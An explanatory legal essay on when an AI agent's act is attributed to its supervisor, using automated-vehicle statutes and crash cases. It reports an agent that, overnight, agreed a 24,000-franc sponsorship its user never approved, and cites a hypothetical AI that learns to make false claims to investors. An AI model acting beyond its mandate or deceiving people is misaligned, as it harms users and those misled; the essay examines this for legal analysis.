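# When an AI agent, and not its human supervisor, counts in law as the one who acted

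## What the law asks when it asks who acted

In law, attribution means deciding whose act something was. The answer is usually obvious, because a particular person signed the letter or drove the car. It is harder when a machine chooses some of the steps itself, as AI agents do. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal over several steps, for example by running code, sending messages or buying things. A person sets the goal and may watch the work. If one of the steps does harm, a court may have to decide whether to treat it as the act of that person, of the business that offered the agent, or of the company that built it. Legislators and judges have made the most progress on this problem in the law of automated vehicles, where a human and a machine share the driving.

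In March 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. *Acting with AI* (Yao 2026) recounts that the agent contacted people around the event while Heyneman slept, negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay. The organizers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Suppose the agent had shown him its first few emails that evening and he had approved each of them before going to bed. He would have set the task and approved some of the steps, but he would never have seen the one that cost him money. Whether he had agreed to the sponsorship would be debatable, because his request was loose enough to support either answer.

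### Four questions and a delivery van

Arguments about such cases tend to confuse four questions: whose act it was, whose fault it was, who must pay, and whether the machine is itself a legal person, able to owe a debt or face a criminal charge.

Who acted, who was at fault, who must pay and who counts as a legal person are separate questions, as an ordinary road accident shows. A courier company's employee glances at his phone while driving his round, runs a red light and hits a cyclist. The employee did the driving, and he was at fault because he drove carelessly. The company will probably have to pay anyway, because an employer is liable for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. The cyclist cannot sue the van, because it is not a legal person.

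Small changes to the facts can change some of these answers and not others. If the driver did everything right and the brakes failed because of a manufacturing defect, he was still driving, but he was not at fault, and the manufacturer may have to pay. If he had left his round to visit a friend across town, the act and the fault would still be his, but the company might owe nothing. If he had blacked out without warning, a court might well find no fault in him, and a criminal court could decide that he was not driving at all in the legal sense, although he was at the wheel.

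### Why the machine cannot be the defendant

If an AI agent replaces an employed driver, the employer can no longer be vicariously liable for the driving. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of lawyers that clarifies how English law applies to new technology, addressed this in its 2026 legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. As the law firm Mishcon de Reya explains in *AI and liability* (2026), the Taskforce reasons that one party can be vicariously liable only for a wrong that another legal person has committed and is liable for. An AI tool is not a legal person, so it cannot commit such a wrong. A company can still be vicariously liable for an employee who misuses the tool. It can also owe a non-delegable duty, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. The Taskforce thinks a hospital with that duty would probably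 be liable for harm done through AI even if it was not careless in allowing its use.

No legal system today treats an AI system as a person that can be sued. The Law Commission, the official law reform body for England and Wales, states in *AI and the Law* (2025) that AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute them. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects the same result in the United States because AI agents cannot pay damages or appear in court. The nearest thing to an exception is Saudi Arabia's 2017 grant of "citizenship" to a robot called Sophia, which some commentators attribute to a desire for publicity.

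Legal persons need not be human. Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) notes that the category already includes corporations, ships and municipalities, and the Law Commission adds temples in India and a river in New Zealand. A legislature could add AI systems, but several American states have instead barred AI personhood, starting with Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024. The Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) lists artificial intelligence with weather, plants and astronomical objects as things that no governmental entity may recognize as persons. Counts of how many states have such laws vary. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) includes North Dakota, but Liebman shows that legislators there removed the ban before passing the bill and left only a general definition of "person". In June 2026 The Regulatory Review listed Tennessee's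 bill as pending, while the Effective Altruism Forum post *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* counts it among four that have passed.

The Law Commission lists reasons for giving some AI systems legal personality, chiefly that it could fill gaps where nobody is liable. The objections are that developers might use it to avoid liability themselves, and that it is unclear how an AI system would hold money for a claimant to collect. A Delaware proposal would provide a source of compensation without making the AI a legal person. According to an account in Fortune (2026), co-written by the state's Secretary of State, an AI agent would run the daily affairs of a new type of company, but the company would own property, take on obligations and be the party to lawsuits. A single member, human or corporate, would have to keep the company adequately funded. This would settle both who pays and whose act it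 was, because the agent's decisions would bind the company. The proposal is only a draft, and nobody had introduced it in the state legislature by 19 November 2026, when Quinn (2026) described it in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*.

### Fault, cause and state of mind

An AI agent cannot be held legally liable, so every claim must be made against a person or a company, on one of a few legal grounds.

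Negligence is the most common claim for accidental harm. A claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused harm. The Law Commission gives the example of a household robot that injures an infant while cleaning, after an enormous number of tests in which it hurt nobody. Its makers would argue that no one could have foreseen the injury, but would probably lose that point. The claimant need only show that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, however unlikely, and a robot moving around a small child could plainly injure the child. But if the makers took all reasonable precautions, they breached no duty, and the family may recover nothing in negligence.

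The Commission also sees a difficulty in the other direction. If everyone expects AI to do unexpected things, perhaps all the harm it does is foreseeable, and foreseeability no longer distinguishes one case from another. Yao accepts that such general foreseeability helps to show that somebody owed a duty, but it does not help to divide the blame between a user and a developer, which is usually what they dispute.

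Causation requires that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct, and that the link between the two is close enough for it to be fair to hold the defendant responsible. English courts relax the "but for" requirement in limited circumstances, where several parties each breached a duty and no single breach was necessary or sufficient for the harm. A party's material contribution can then be enough, and the Taskforce sees no reason in principle why this approach should not apply to AI.

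A later event can also break the causal link between an act and a harm. American lawyers call such an event a superseding cause if it is so unforeseeable or extraordinary that it relieves the earlier wrongdoer of liability. If a mechanic's sloppy repair leaves a van stranded at the roadside and a stranger deliberately drives it into a crowd, few courts would hold the mechanic liable for the attack. When the harm involves an AI system, a developer may argue that the superseding cause was an act or omission by the human supervisor, the person expected to watch the system and step in. A defendant may also point to the AI system's own surprising output, though California, for one, has barred defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

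Courts can divide fault among several parties, and in most American states a jury can do so by percentage. If a claimant loses $100,000 and the jury puts 30 percent of the fault on the claimant, 50 percent on a driver and 20 percent on a manufacturer, the claimant recovers $70,000. Some states let the claimant collect the whole $70,000 from either defendant, so the manufacturer may have to pay more than its $20,000 share. English courts also reduce damages for a claimant's own carelessness. The Taskforce gives the example of a person who follows a route planned by an AI, knowing that it leads through serious and avoidable hazards.

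Under strict liability for defective products, a producer is liable if the claimant shows that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, with no need to prove carelessness. The European regime, which dates from the 1980s, also allows claims against importers and sometimes suppliers, so an injured person does not have to pursue a distant manufacturer. Product law developed around physical goods, and how far it covers software is still open. Frankfurt Kurnit expects claimants to argue that an AI agent was defective because, for instance, it did not require human approval before high-stakes actions.

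A crime usually requires both an act and a state of mind, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness, which is roughly the conscious taking of an unreasonable risk. The Law Commission imagines a company that lets an AI system write and send all its messages to investors. The system learns that false claims win more business and starts making them. English law punishes anyone who knowingly or recklessly makes a false statement to induce an investment. But even if a court treated the messages as the company's own, there might be no crime. No employee read them, so it is hard to say that the company knew they were false, and to prove recklessness the prosecution would have to show that the company was aware of the risk and unreasonable in taking it.

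### What happens inside an agent's run

With a plain chatbot, few steps separate the human from any harm. In Yao's example, a user asks for a draft email, the model writes it, and the user decides whether to send it. An agent asked to book the cheapest flight to a conference may search several airlines, compare prices, enter the payment details and buy the ticket with no further human input.

Most current agents work in a loop around a language model, which by itself only produces text. The user gives an instruction. The model breaks it into smaller goals and proposes an action, such as a web search or a payment, in a form that the surrounding software can execute. Each such action is called a tool call. The software carries it out and returns the result to the model as text, which the model uses to produce the next step, which may include a changed plan. A setting called the permission mode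 determines which tool calls run immediately and which need a human's approval first. The software can keep an interaction log, a time-stamped record of instructions, tool calls, approvals and results.

Yao would make that log the main evidence in court. Judges would look for the moment when the run left the undertaking the user had authorized, and would not try to reconstruct what the user privately meant or what went on inside the model. In the Davos case, that moment would be somewhere between the first email and the promise to pay. The approach works best with one agent and one thread. Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, interviewed in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026), describes an agent that spreads a task across thousands of subagents, after which no human can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions. Even a complete log of such a run might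 be of little use to a jury.

Several parties are involved when an AI system is used. The user gives the instruction, the developer builds the system, and the deployer uses it in its own business or service. The developer and deployer are often different companies, with others between them. The Law Commission describes a hospital that buys a diagnostic system from a contractor. The contractor adapted a general model from a third company, using data that a fourth prepared. The hospital can stop using the system at any time but had little say in its design. The data company never meets a patient but may have had a large influence on the system's errors.

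### What cars add

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation in six levels.

| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or momentary help at most | Drives |
| 1 | Either steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed together | Supervises throughout, ready to step in at once |
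| 3 | Performs the whole driving task in set conditions | May stop watching the road, but must take over on request |
| 4 | Performs the whole task within its limits, with no human fallback | Nothing, within those limits |
| 5 | Performs the whole task wherever a human could drive | Nothing |

A feature at Level 3 or above is called an automated driving system. Waymo's driverless taxis, which by mid-2025 were carrying passengers in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, are Level 4. The levels classify a feature by its design, not by what it was doing at a given moment, so a driver who has switched off a Level 2 feature is driving an ordinary car.

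Cars provide the best available evidence on action shared between a human and a machine. Control of steering or braking passes back and forth between the two, sometimes within seconds. Many vehicles store data on speed, braking and driver inputs from the moments before a crash, and injured people, drivers, manufacturers and prosecutors have gone to court over what those records mean. AI agents have logs but, so far, very little case law. The comparison is limited because driving is one task under one set of public rules, and the person in the driver's seat is supposed to be in charge, whereas an agent's task is whatever the user typed.

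Three tests from the car disputes also apply to AI agents. *Engagement state* is whether the system was switched on at the relevant moment, and for which parts of the task. *Control authority* is the right and the practical ability to direct or stop the system. A *foreseeable override* is a human intervention, or a failure to intervene, that the system's maker should have expected and designed for.

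These names are labels, and no court has adopted the three as a set for AI agents, but existing rules already depend on the questions behind them. Some state statutes treat an automated driving system as the vehicle's operator while it is engaged. Courts have long considered who had the right to control a worker's methods when deciding whether a company is liable for what that worker did, and in product cases they ask what use and misuse a manufacturer should have foreseen. In Heyneman's case, the questions would be whether the agent was running with the power to make commitments or only to write emails, whether he had any practical way to stop it during the night, and whether its maker should have expected him to be asleep.

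## Engagement state: was the system switched on, and for what?

The engagement test depends on which state a system was in at the relevant moment. A car's system may be off, steering only, controlling only speed, or doing all the driving, much as an AI agent may be running, paused or waiting for approval. If a driverless taxi turns across a cyclist's path while its system is on, most people would say that the system, not the passenger, was driving. That answer assumes that whoever performs a task is the one who acts, that the engagement state shows who was performing it, and that the state that counts is the one at the moment of harm.

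All three hold for the taxi, but not in every case. Legislatures have sometimes defined the driver as a person who did none of the driving. In a partly automated car, the system can be on while the human is still the driver. A system can also switch itself off less than a second before a crash.

### Whoever does the driving

Google was designing a car without a steering wheel or pedals, and in November 2015 it asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety agency, who the car's driver was. Federal safety standards referred to a driver, which the regulations defined as the occupant sitting immediately behind the steering control. Google suggested that "driver" might mean nothing in such a car, that it might mean the self-driving system, or that the driver's position might be the front left seat. NHTSA (2016) chose the self-driving system. Because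 no occupant could drive the car, the agency took the driver to be "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving".

This is a plain official statement of the first premise, but it settled little. NHTSA confined its answer to the facts Google had described and warned that it might revoke the answer. It was also interpreting design standards, not deciding who is responsible for a crash. Even under those standards, calling the system the driver did not solve Google's problem. One standard required a foot control for the brakes, and NHTSA noted that the system had no feet, so Google would need an exemption or a change to the rule. Another required certain indicators to be visible to the driver, and NHTSA had no test for whether they were visible to a computer.

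Florida had already given a different answer. Under the Florida Legislature's *CS/HB 1207* (2012), the operator of an autonomous vehicle was the person who caused its technology to engage, even if that person was not in the car. The Florida Senate's *Autonomous vehicles; operation* (2016) gives the same rule. This rejects the first premise, because the operator is the person who started the driving, even if someone or something else did it. The rule had the advantage that there was always a human to hold to account. But as worded, it could have made a taxi passenger the operator because she tapped a "start ride" button, although she had no influence over what the car did afterwards.

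The legislature replaced that rule in 2019. Section 316.85 of the Florida Statutes, set out in the Florida Senate's *Autonomous vehicles; operation; compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws; testing* (2024), now provides that the automated driving system, "when engaged, shall be deemed to be the operator", whether or not a person is in the vehicle. The rule applies "for purposes of this chapter", the state's traffic code, and only "unless the context otherwise requires". It therefore determines who legally counts as having run a red light, but does not by itself determine who compensates the person the car hit. Smatko (2026), in *Personal Injury Claims Involving Autonomous Vehicles in Florida*, found no reported Florida decision on an injury claim involving a fully autonomous vehicle, so it is unclear how much weight a court would give the rule in such a claim.

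### Texas separates the driver from the person who gets the ticket

In 2017, Texas made the owner of an automated driving system the vehicle's operator while the system was engaged, but "solely" for assessing compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws (FindLaw, *Operator of Automated Motor Vehicle*, 2024). The same section treated the system as licensed to drive.

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* (2025) rewrote the section, effective 1 September 2025. An engaged automated driving system now "is the operator of the vehicle", "including for purposes of" traffic law, where the old text said "solely". Under the next subsection, any traffic citation goes to the vehicle's owner or, if a company operates the vehicle under a state authorization, to the authorization holder. According to the TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, companies that carry goods or passengers without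 a human driver have needed that authorization since 28 May 2026, but people who use their own vehicles privately do not need it.

If a driverless taxi runs a red light in Austin today, Texas law treats the system as having run it, and the company gets the ticket. The old rule reached a similar result by treating the owner as the driver. The new rule identifies the actor and the liable party separately, so the law doesn't have to treat the company as the driver or the software as able to pay a fine. Employers' liability already separates a courier from his company in this way, but it requires the courier to be a legal person who committed a wrong. Texas avoids that difficulty for traffic offenses by specifying who gets the ticket.

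It still matters that the system is the operator. An occupant of a Level 4 car in Texas needs no driver's license while the system is engaged, because the occupant is not driving. But a private owner may get a ticket for a maneuver she could neither predict nor prevent.

The drafting also leaves a gap at Level 3. The rule that the system is the operator covers any motor vehicle with a system of Level 3 or above, but the citation rule covers only an "automated motor vehicle", which the Act defines as one capable of Level 4 or Level 5. In a car whose most advanced feature is Level 3, the system is therefore the operator while it drives, but the citation rule does not determine who receives the ticket. A police officer would presumably give it to the person in the driver's seat, who could reply that he was not the operator.

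### Why a Level 2 driver is still driving

None of this helps a driver who is using Tesla's Autopilot. Florida's statutory definition covers only systems that can perform the entire "dynamic driving task" on a sustained basis, and Texas requires Level 3 or higher. The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of driving: steering, braking, watching the road, and deciding when to turn or change lanes. Both states exclude the choice of destination, so a passenger who types in an address is not driving. A Level 2 system such as Autopilot relies on the human to watch the road, so it falls outside both definitions.

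NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which requires companies to report certain crashes, describes the Level 2 driver as someone who must remain "fully and continuously engaged in the driving task". This applies whatever the product is called, and Tesla classifies its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) feature as Level 2.

The second premise therefore needs a qualification. If a Level 2 system was on, software was turning the wheel, but the software was not necessarily the driver. Considering what the system was on for, as a defender of the test might, explains why an attentive human is still the driver. Level 2 covers steering and speed but never supervision, so the human still performs part of the task. This doesn't explain why a driver who has fallen asleep, and so performs no part of it, is still the driver in law. He is the driver because the job is his whether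 he does it or not. At Level 2, then, the legal driver is whoever was supposed to be driving, while at Level 4 the law can consider what was actually driving.

A legislature could draw the line elsewhere. Florida's *SB 1616* (2026), as filed in the Senate, used a broader category, "advanced driving system", which expressly included Level 2. A single category for both kinds of system would let a legislature impose duties on their makers without deciding who was driving.

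### When only part of the system is on

Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which manages speed, and Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. A driver can cancel one and leave the other running, sometimes without realizing it.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), which closed the agency's investigation of Autopilot, covers 956 crashes in which the system was initially alleged to be in use. NHTSA examined 446 of them in detail. In 55 of those, the driver appeared to have inadvertently switched off Autosteer by turning the wheel hard enough to override it. Cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed as it drifted out of its lane. In 43 of the 55, the crash came less than five seconds after the override. Competing systems that NHTSA tested paused steering assistance when the driver turned the wheel, then resumed it automatically.

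The engagement test gives a clear answer if it is applied to each function separately. These crashes happened because the car left its lane after steering had gone back to the human, who did not know it had. NHTSA attributed the crashes to inattentive drivers in combination with Autopilot's design, a judgment about fault and cause that cannot be determined from the engagement state.

A driver can also override the speed control while the software is on, as in *Benavides v. Tesla*, where the driver had his foot on the accelerator while Autopilot was steering. On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 in Katy, Texas, went straight through an intersection where it had to turn right. It hit a house and killed a person inside. Fortune (2026) reported that the driver told police the self-driving software was on. He faces a manslaughter charge, according to Global News' *Tesla driver in fatal Texas crash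 pressed accelerator 100%, NTSB probe says* (2026).

The preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, partly supports the driver. According to the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), he "had engaged" Full Self-Driving (Supervised) when the car crashed. But data from the car indicated that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100 percent, and the car was going faster than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said that the system was not engaged, Transport Topics (2026) reported. Both descriptions may refer to the same facts, that the driver had switched the feature on and it was no longer controlling the speed. Either way, the driver controlled the speed, and a court would learn more by asking who controlled speed and who controlled steering than by asking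 whether the system was "engaged".

### When the system is on in the wrong place

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it was designed for, such as certain types of road, weather or times of day. A driver can sometimes switch the system on outside that domain. NHTSA closely reviewed 106 crashes for *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) and found that in about a quarter of them the main factor appeared to be the use of Autopilot where the owner's manual warned of limitations, such as on ordinary roads with cross traffic or in rain, snow or ice.

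A person who uses a Level 2 highway system on a country lane is still the driver, as he was on the highway. The misuse is relevant to whether he was at fault and, if Tesla should have expected it, to whether Tesla was too.

At Level 3 and above, the wording of the statute can affect whether a system used outside its design conditions counts as the operator. The Texas rule applies whenever the system is engaged, and the Act's definition of the driving task is not limited to the conditions for which the system was designed. A system switched on in a snowstorm it could not handle would therefore still be the operator. Florida defines the driving task as the functions needed to operate a vehicle "within its specific operational design domain, if any". A company could argue from those words that a system outside its domain was not performing the driving task, so the deeming rule did not apply.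 The other side would answer that the definition concerns what a system is capable of, and that using it in the wrong place does not change its capability. The second reading seems better, because under the first a passenger would become the driver when the system left its domain, without anyone telling her.

### When the system switches off just before impact

The third premise, that the moment of harm is the one to examine, is weakest when the system disengages just before a crash. NHTSA's 2022 review covered 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot had hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles, or equipment at such scenes. On average, Autopilot aborted control less than one second before the first impact. In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. In the eleven crashes for which NHTSA had detailed data, no driver took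 evasive action between five and two seconds before impact, although all eleven had their hands on the wheel.

At the moment of impact, the system will often be off and the human driving. In a Level 2 car the human counts as the driver anyway, but looking only at that moment hides the fact that Autopilot had been steering toward a parked fire engine for several seconds. In a Level 3 or Level 4 car, it could change who counts as the operator. The Florida and Texas statutes apply "when" the system is engaged, as do the British rules that protect a driver while an authorized feature is engaged, and neither American operator rule takes account of the seconds before. Read literally, the American rules would let a system drive into danger and then make a human the operator with no time to do anything. NHTSA drew no conclusion about why Autopilot disengaged so late, and its finding is not evidence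 that Tesla designed the system to escape blame, but the statutory problem would exist whatever the reason.

NHTSA's crash-reporting rules avoid the snapshot. Under the order as it has stood since 16 June 2025, a company must report a qualifying crash if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. "Engaged" includes a failed attempt to switch the system on during that period. The 2025 amendments kept the 30-second window but relaxed other requirements:

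- Companies have five days to report the most serious crashes, a deadline that the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* lists among the key changes.
- A tow-away is no longer enough on its own to make a Level 2 crash reportable, as it was when NHTSA (2022) published its first summary of the reports.
- Minor crashes involving automated driving systems are subject to a $1,000 damage threshold, with exceptions such as a crash involving no other vehicle.

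In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA refused a request to drop Level 2 from the order and said it planned to turn the order into a regulation.

Courts should not use NHTSA's 30-second window as a rule for attributing crashes. The window is deliberately broad because NHTSA uses it to find crashes worth investigating. It would include a crash in which the driver switched the system off, drove normally for 20 seconds and then carelessly hit a parked car.

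It would be sounder to examine the period in which somebody could still have avoided the harm, which differs from crash to crash. NHTSA's 2024 analysis covered 109 frontal crashes with enough data to estimate this period. An attentive driver would have seen the hazard at least five seconds ahead in 59 of them, and at least ten seconds ahead in 19. If an automated driving system was on throughout that period except for the last half second, it is more accurate to say that the system drove the car into the obstacle. How long a human needs before the driving counts as his again is a question about handover.

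### Proving the state: *Miller v. Averett*

A court can use the engagement state only if someone can prove it. Reports to the government are weak evidence of it. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe three fatal crashes in which partly redacted federal filings listed one of Tesla's systems as engaged. Under NHTSA's definition, "engaged" could cover a system that was off at impact. NHTSA also lets companies claim confidentiality for the system version, the narrative, and whether the car was within its operational design domain, which are among the details a reader most needs. Of the 956 crashes in NHTSA's Autopilot analysis, the agency set aside 81 because Autopilot was unrelated to the crash or not fully engaged, and 131 because the agency could not reach a conclusion.

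Data from the car is much better evidence than the driver's account. In Katy, it contradicted an important part of what the driver had told police. Cases are harder when fire has destroyed the data.

On 17 February 2023, Heath Miller was driving a 2023 Tesla Model Y in New York when it collided head-on with a car driven by Peter Smith, killing everyone in both cars. Miller's widow sued Smith's estate and Tesla. Her seven claims against Tesla included defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. Tesla asked the court to dismiss them at the outset, arguing that Miller alone had caused the crash.

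Tesla had no record showing that Autopilot was off, but it concluded that the car had been going too fast for the system to be on. Its engineer, James Walker, calculated from a nearby beach's surveillance footage that the Model Y was traveling at least 99 mph and probably more than 100. The owner's manual stated that Autopilot and Autosteer disengage automatically above 90 mph and that a driver cannot activate them at such speeds. Tesla added that Miller's blood alcohol was 0.25 percent, more than three times the legal limit, and that the police blamed his intoxication and improper lane use. The fire had damaged the car's event data recorder so badly that the police could not extract its contents. Tesla argued that the plaintiff therefore could not offer any data to show that the system had failed.

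The plaintiff disputed the first step of the inference, that the car in the footage was Miller's. Her expert, George Meinschein, said that it had marker lamps that are not on the rear of a 2023 Model Y. If he is right, the speed estimate is irrelevant to the crash. She also argued that nobody could properly test Tesla's analysis until Tesla produced the data, photographs and video that the vehicle's systems had stored, which it had not yet done.

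In *Miller v Averett* (2026), Justice Peter Sweeney of the Supreme Court, Kings County, a New York trial court, refused to dismiss any of the claims. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they amount to a legal claim. A defendant's evidence can defeat the allegations only if it shows that an alleged fact is "not a fact at all" and that there is no significant dispute about it. Tesla's evidence did not show this. The ruling does not establish that Autopilot was on, and Tesla may still win.

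Even if the filmed car was Miller's, Tesla can infer from the manual only that the system was off while the car was traveling above 90 mph, not when the car passed that speed or whether Autopilot had been on until then. Autopilot has switched off late in other crashes, so a court should also ask about the preceding seconds.

Investigators can still soundly infer from a system's operating limits that it was off, as they did for another burned Tesla. A Model S crashed near Spring, Texas, in April 2021, killing both occupants, and some people speculated that Autopilot had been driving. NTSB (2021) reported that investigators tested a similar car there and found that cruise control would work but Autosteer would not. They also recovered data, including the car's speed, from its fire-damaged recorder. The final finding, according to Fortune (2023), was that Autopilot could not have been in use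 because the road had no lane lines. Cruise control would not have gone above 30 mph there, and the car had reached 67. Unlike Tesla in *Miller*, the NTSB tested the limits on the same road and knew that the speed data came from the car that crashed.

A plaintiff must ordinarily prove her case, so she is the one harmed when a fire destroys the car's record. Miller's widow avoided that result only because of the stage her case had reached. At trial, the better rule would make the missing evidence count mostly against the manufacturer, which decides what the car records, how well the recorder withstands a fire, and whether the car sends a copy elsewhere. The driver decides none of these things and, in a fatal crash, cannot testify. Tesla receives data remotely from some crashes, but NHTSA found gaps, because the transmission needs a cellular connection and an intact antenna, and Tesla largely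 receives data only when an airbag or similar device has fired. In *Miller*, the fire itself is also in dispute. If a defect in the car caused it, counting the missing record against the plaintiff would let Tesla benefit from its own defect.

The strongest argument for leaving the loss with the plaintiff is that drivers would falsely blame the software whenever the evidence was gone. Katy shows that this danger is real, and it is a good reason not to presume the system was on whenever a recorder burns. A narrower rule would be enough, requiring a manufacturer that says its system was off to produce every copy of the data it holds and then prove its claim. If it cannot prove this, the jury should decide from the other evidence, and the plaintiff would still have to prove that a defect caused the crash. Tesla could then use its stored data, if that data supports it, to show that Miller was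 driving without Autopilot, but it could not use the loss of the recorder against his widow.

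## Control authority: who could direct or stop the act?

A record that a system was on shows what the software was doing, but not whether anyone could have made it do something else. When Sebastian Heyneman's agent agreed to the Davos sponsorship, he had the right to call it off and could presumably have shut the agent down from his computer, but he was asleep. A guest who was awake and saw the negotiation on Heyneman's screen would have had time to end it, but no right to touch the computer.

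Control authority has three parts, which can belong to different people. *Legal authority* is the right or duty to direct the system. *Technical means* are working controls, such as a brake pedal or a stop button. *Practical opportunity* is enough time, information and attention to use those controls. Rules often depend only on legal authority, so someone who falls asleep while driving a partly automated (Level 2) car is still the driver in law.

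### The right to control a worker

Courts have long used legal authority over a worker to decide when a business must pay for that worker's mistakes. An employer is generally vicariously liable for the negligence of its employees but not of its independent contractors. Open Casebook, a collection of free law textbooks, contrasts a store clerk, whose hours and pay the owner sets, with an electrician who charges his own fees and brings his own tools. The store pays if the clerk carelessly drops a box on a customer, but a customer hurt by a live wire the electrician left hanging will usually have to sue the electrician, unless the store was careless too.

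The main difference between an employee and an independent contractor is whether the hirer has the right to control how the worker does the job. The Supreme Court of California explained what that right means in *Ayala v. Antelope Valley Newspapers* (2014). Four newspaper carriers claimed that a publisher had denied them overtime and breaks by wrongly treating them as contractors. The court had to decide only whether the carriers could sue as a group. The trial judge had refused to let them because the publisher supervised some carriers more closely than others, for example in how they folded the papers.

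The Supreme Court held that the judge had compared the wrong thing, because the test is how much control the hirer has the right to exercise, even if it never does so. Perhaps the strongest evidence of that right is the power to dismiss the worker without cause, because a hirer with that power can insist on obedience. Courts also consider secondary factors, such as who supplies the tools and whether the worker is paid by the hour or by the job. They start with the written contract, but it is not conclusive if the parties' conduct shows that their real rights were different. California has since adopted a stricter test for many wage claims, but the right to control remains the usual test when an injured person sues over a worker's carelessness.

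The same question arises when one firm lends a worker to another. In *Tarron v. Bowen Machine & Fabricating Inc*, an Arizona court explained that judges typically ask whether the lending firm actually controlled the acts that caused the injury or kept a right to control them.

A company that has never told its courier how to drive may therefore owe money to everyone he injures. This makes sense for deciding who must pay, since otherwise a company could avoid liability by ignoring how its couriers drove. But a court can hold the company liable without treating it as the driver. The test would work badly for deciding whose act something was, because a supervisor would count as the actor even if she had no chance to use her right to control the act. It also does not make a company vicariously liable for an AI agent, since the agent is not a legal person, although some lawyers propose treating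 agents like contractors by analogy.

### The test driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Uber was testing a modified Volvo in Tempe, Arizona, with the automated driving system on and Rafaela Vasquez in the driver's seat to take over if it failed. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, it could no longer prevent one within its braking limits. Uber had designed it not to brake merely to soften an impact, relying on Vasquez to do that. Vasquez looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car struck and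 killed Herzberg.

Vasquez had legal authority because Uber had given her the job of watching the car. In JURIST's *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law*, law professor William Widen and engineer Philip Koopman point out that Uber described the car as Level 4, and a finished Level 4 car needs no human to intervene. This one was a prototype, so Uber assigned a person to watch it. Vasquez also had the technical means to control the car because she could take over the steering and brakes.

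Vasquez's practical opportunity to prevent the crash is harder to assess. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time. Vasquez had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down toward the place where she had put her personal phone, which was streaming a video throughout. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports a different account from her lawyers, who said that the video was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and that she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone.

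The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to a neighboring county to decide on charges. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), concluded that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, but gave no reasons. She sent the rest of the case back, recommending that an expert work out what Vasquez, the person in the driver's seat, "would or should have seen". That question concerned Vasquez's practical opportunity to prevent the crash. Her letter does not discuss what Uber could have done to prevent it.

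Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offense of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge that she had had "one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer replied that Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, and that a crash was therefore only a matter of time. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury decided between these arguments.

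### Kevin Aziz Riad

Kevin Aziz Riad, a limousine driver, was using Autopilot in his Tesla on 29 December 2019 when a Los Angeles freeway became a city street. The car continued at 74 mph, hit a Honda Civic at an intersection and killed Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Prosecutors charged Riad in October 2021 with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. He appears to be the first person in the United States to face a felony charge over a fatal crash in a car with a partly automated system, according to Krisher and Dazio (2022). The charging documents do not mention Autopilot.

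The software did come up at a preliminary hearing in May 2022, according to Courthouse News' *Judge orders trial in Tesla autopilot manslaughter case*. A Tesla engineer testified that Riad had switched Autopilot on about 20 minutes before the crash and had set the speed himself, finally to 75 mph. His hands were on the wheel, so the car gave him no warning. There was no sign that he braked or steered. The prosecutor argued that doing nothing showed reckless disregard for others. Riad's lawyer said that driving at 74 mph on a city street would normally earn a ticket, and that there was no direct evidence that the light was red, though a witness had told police that it was. The judge sent the case to trial.

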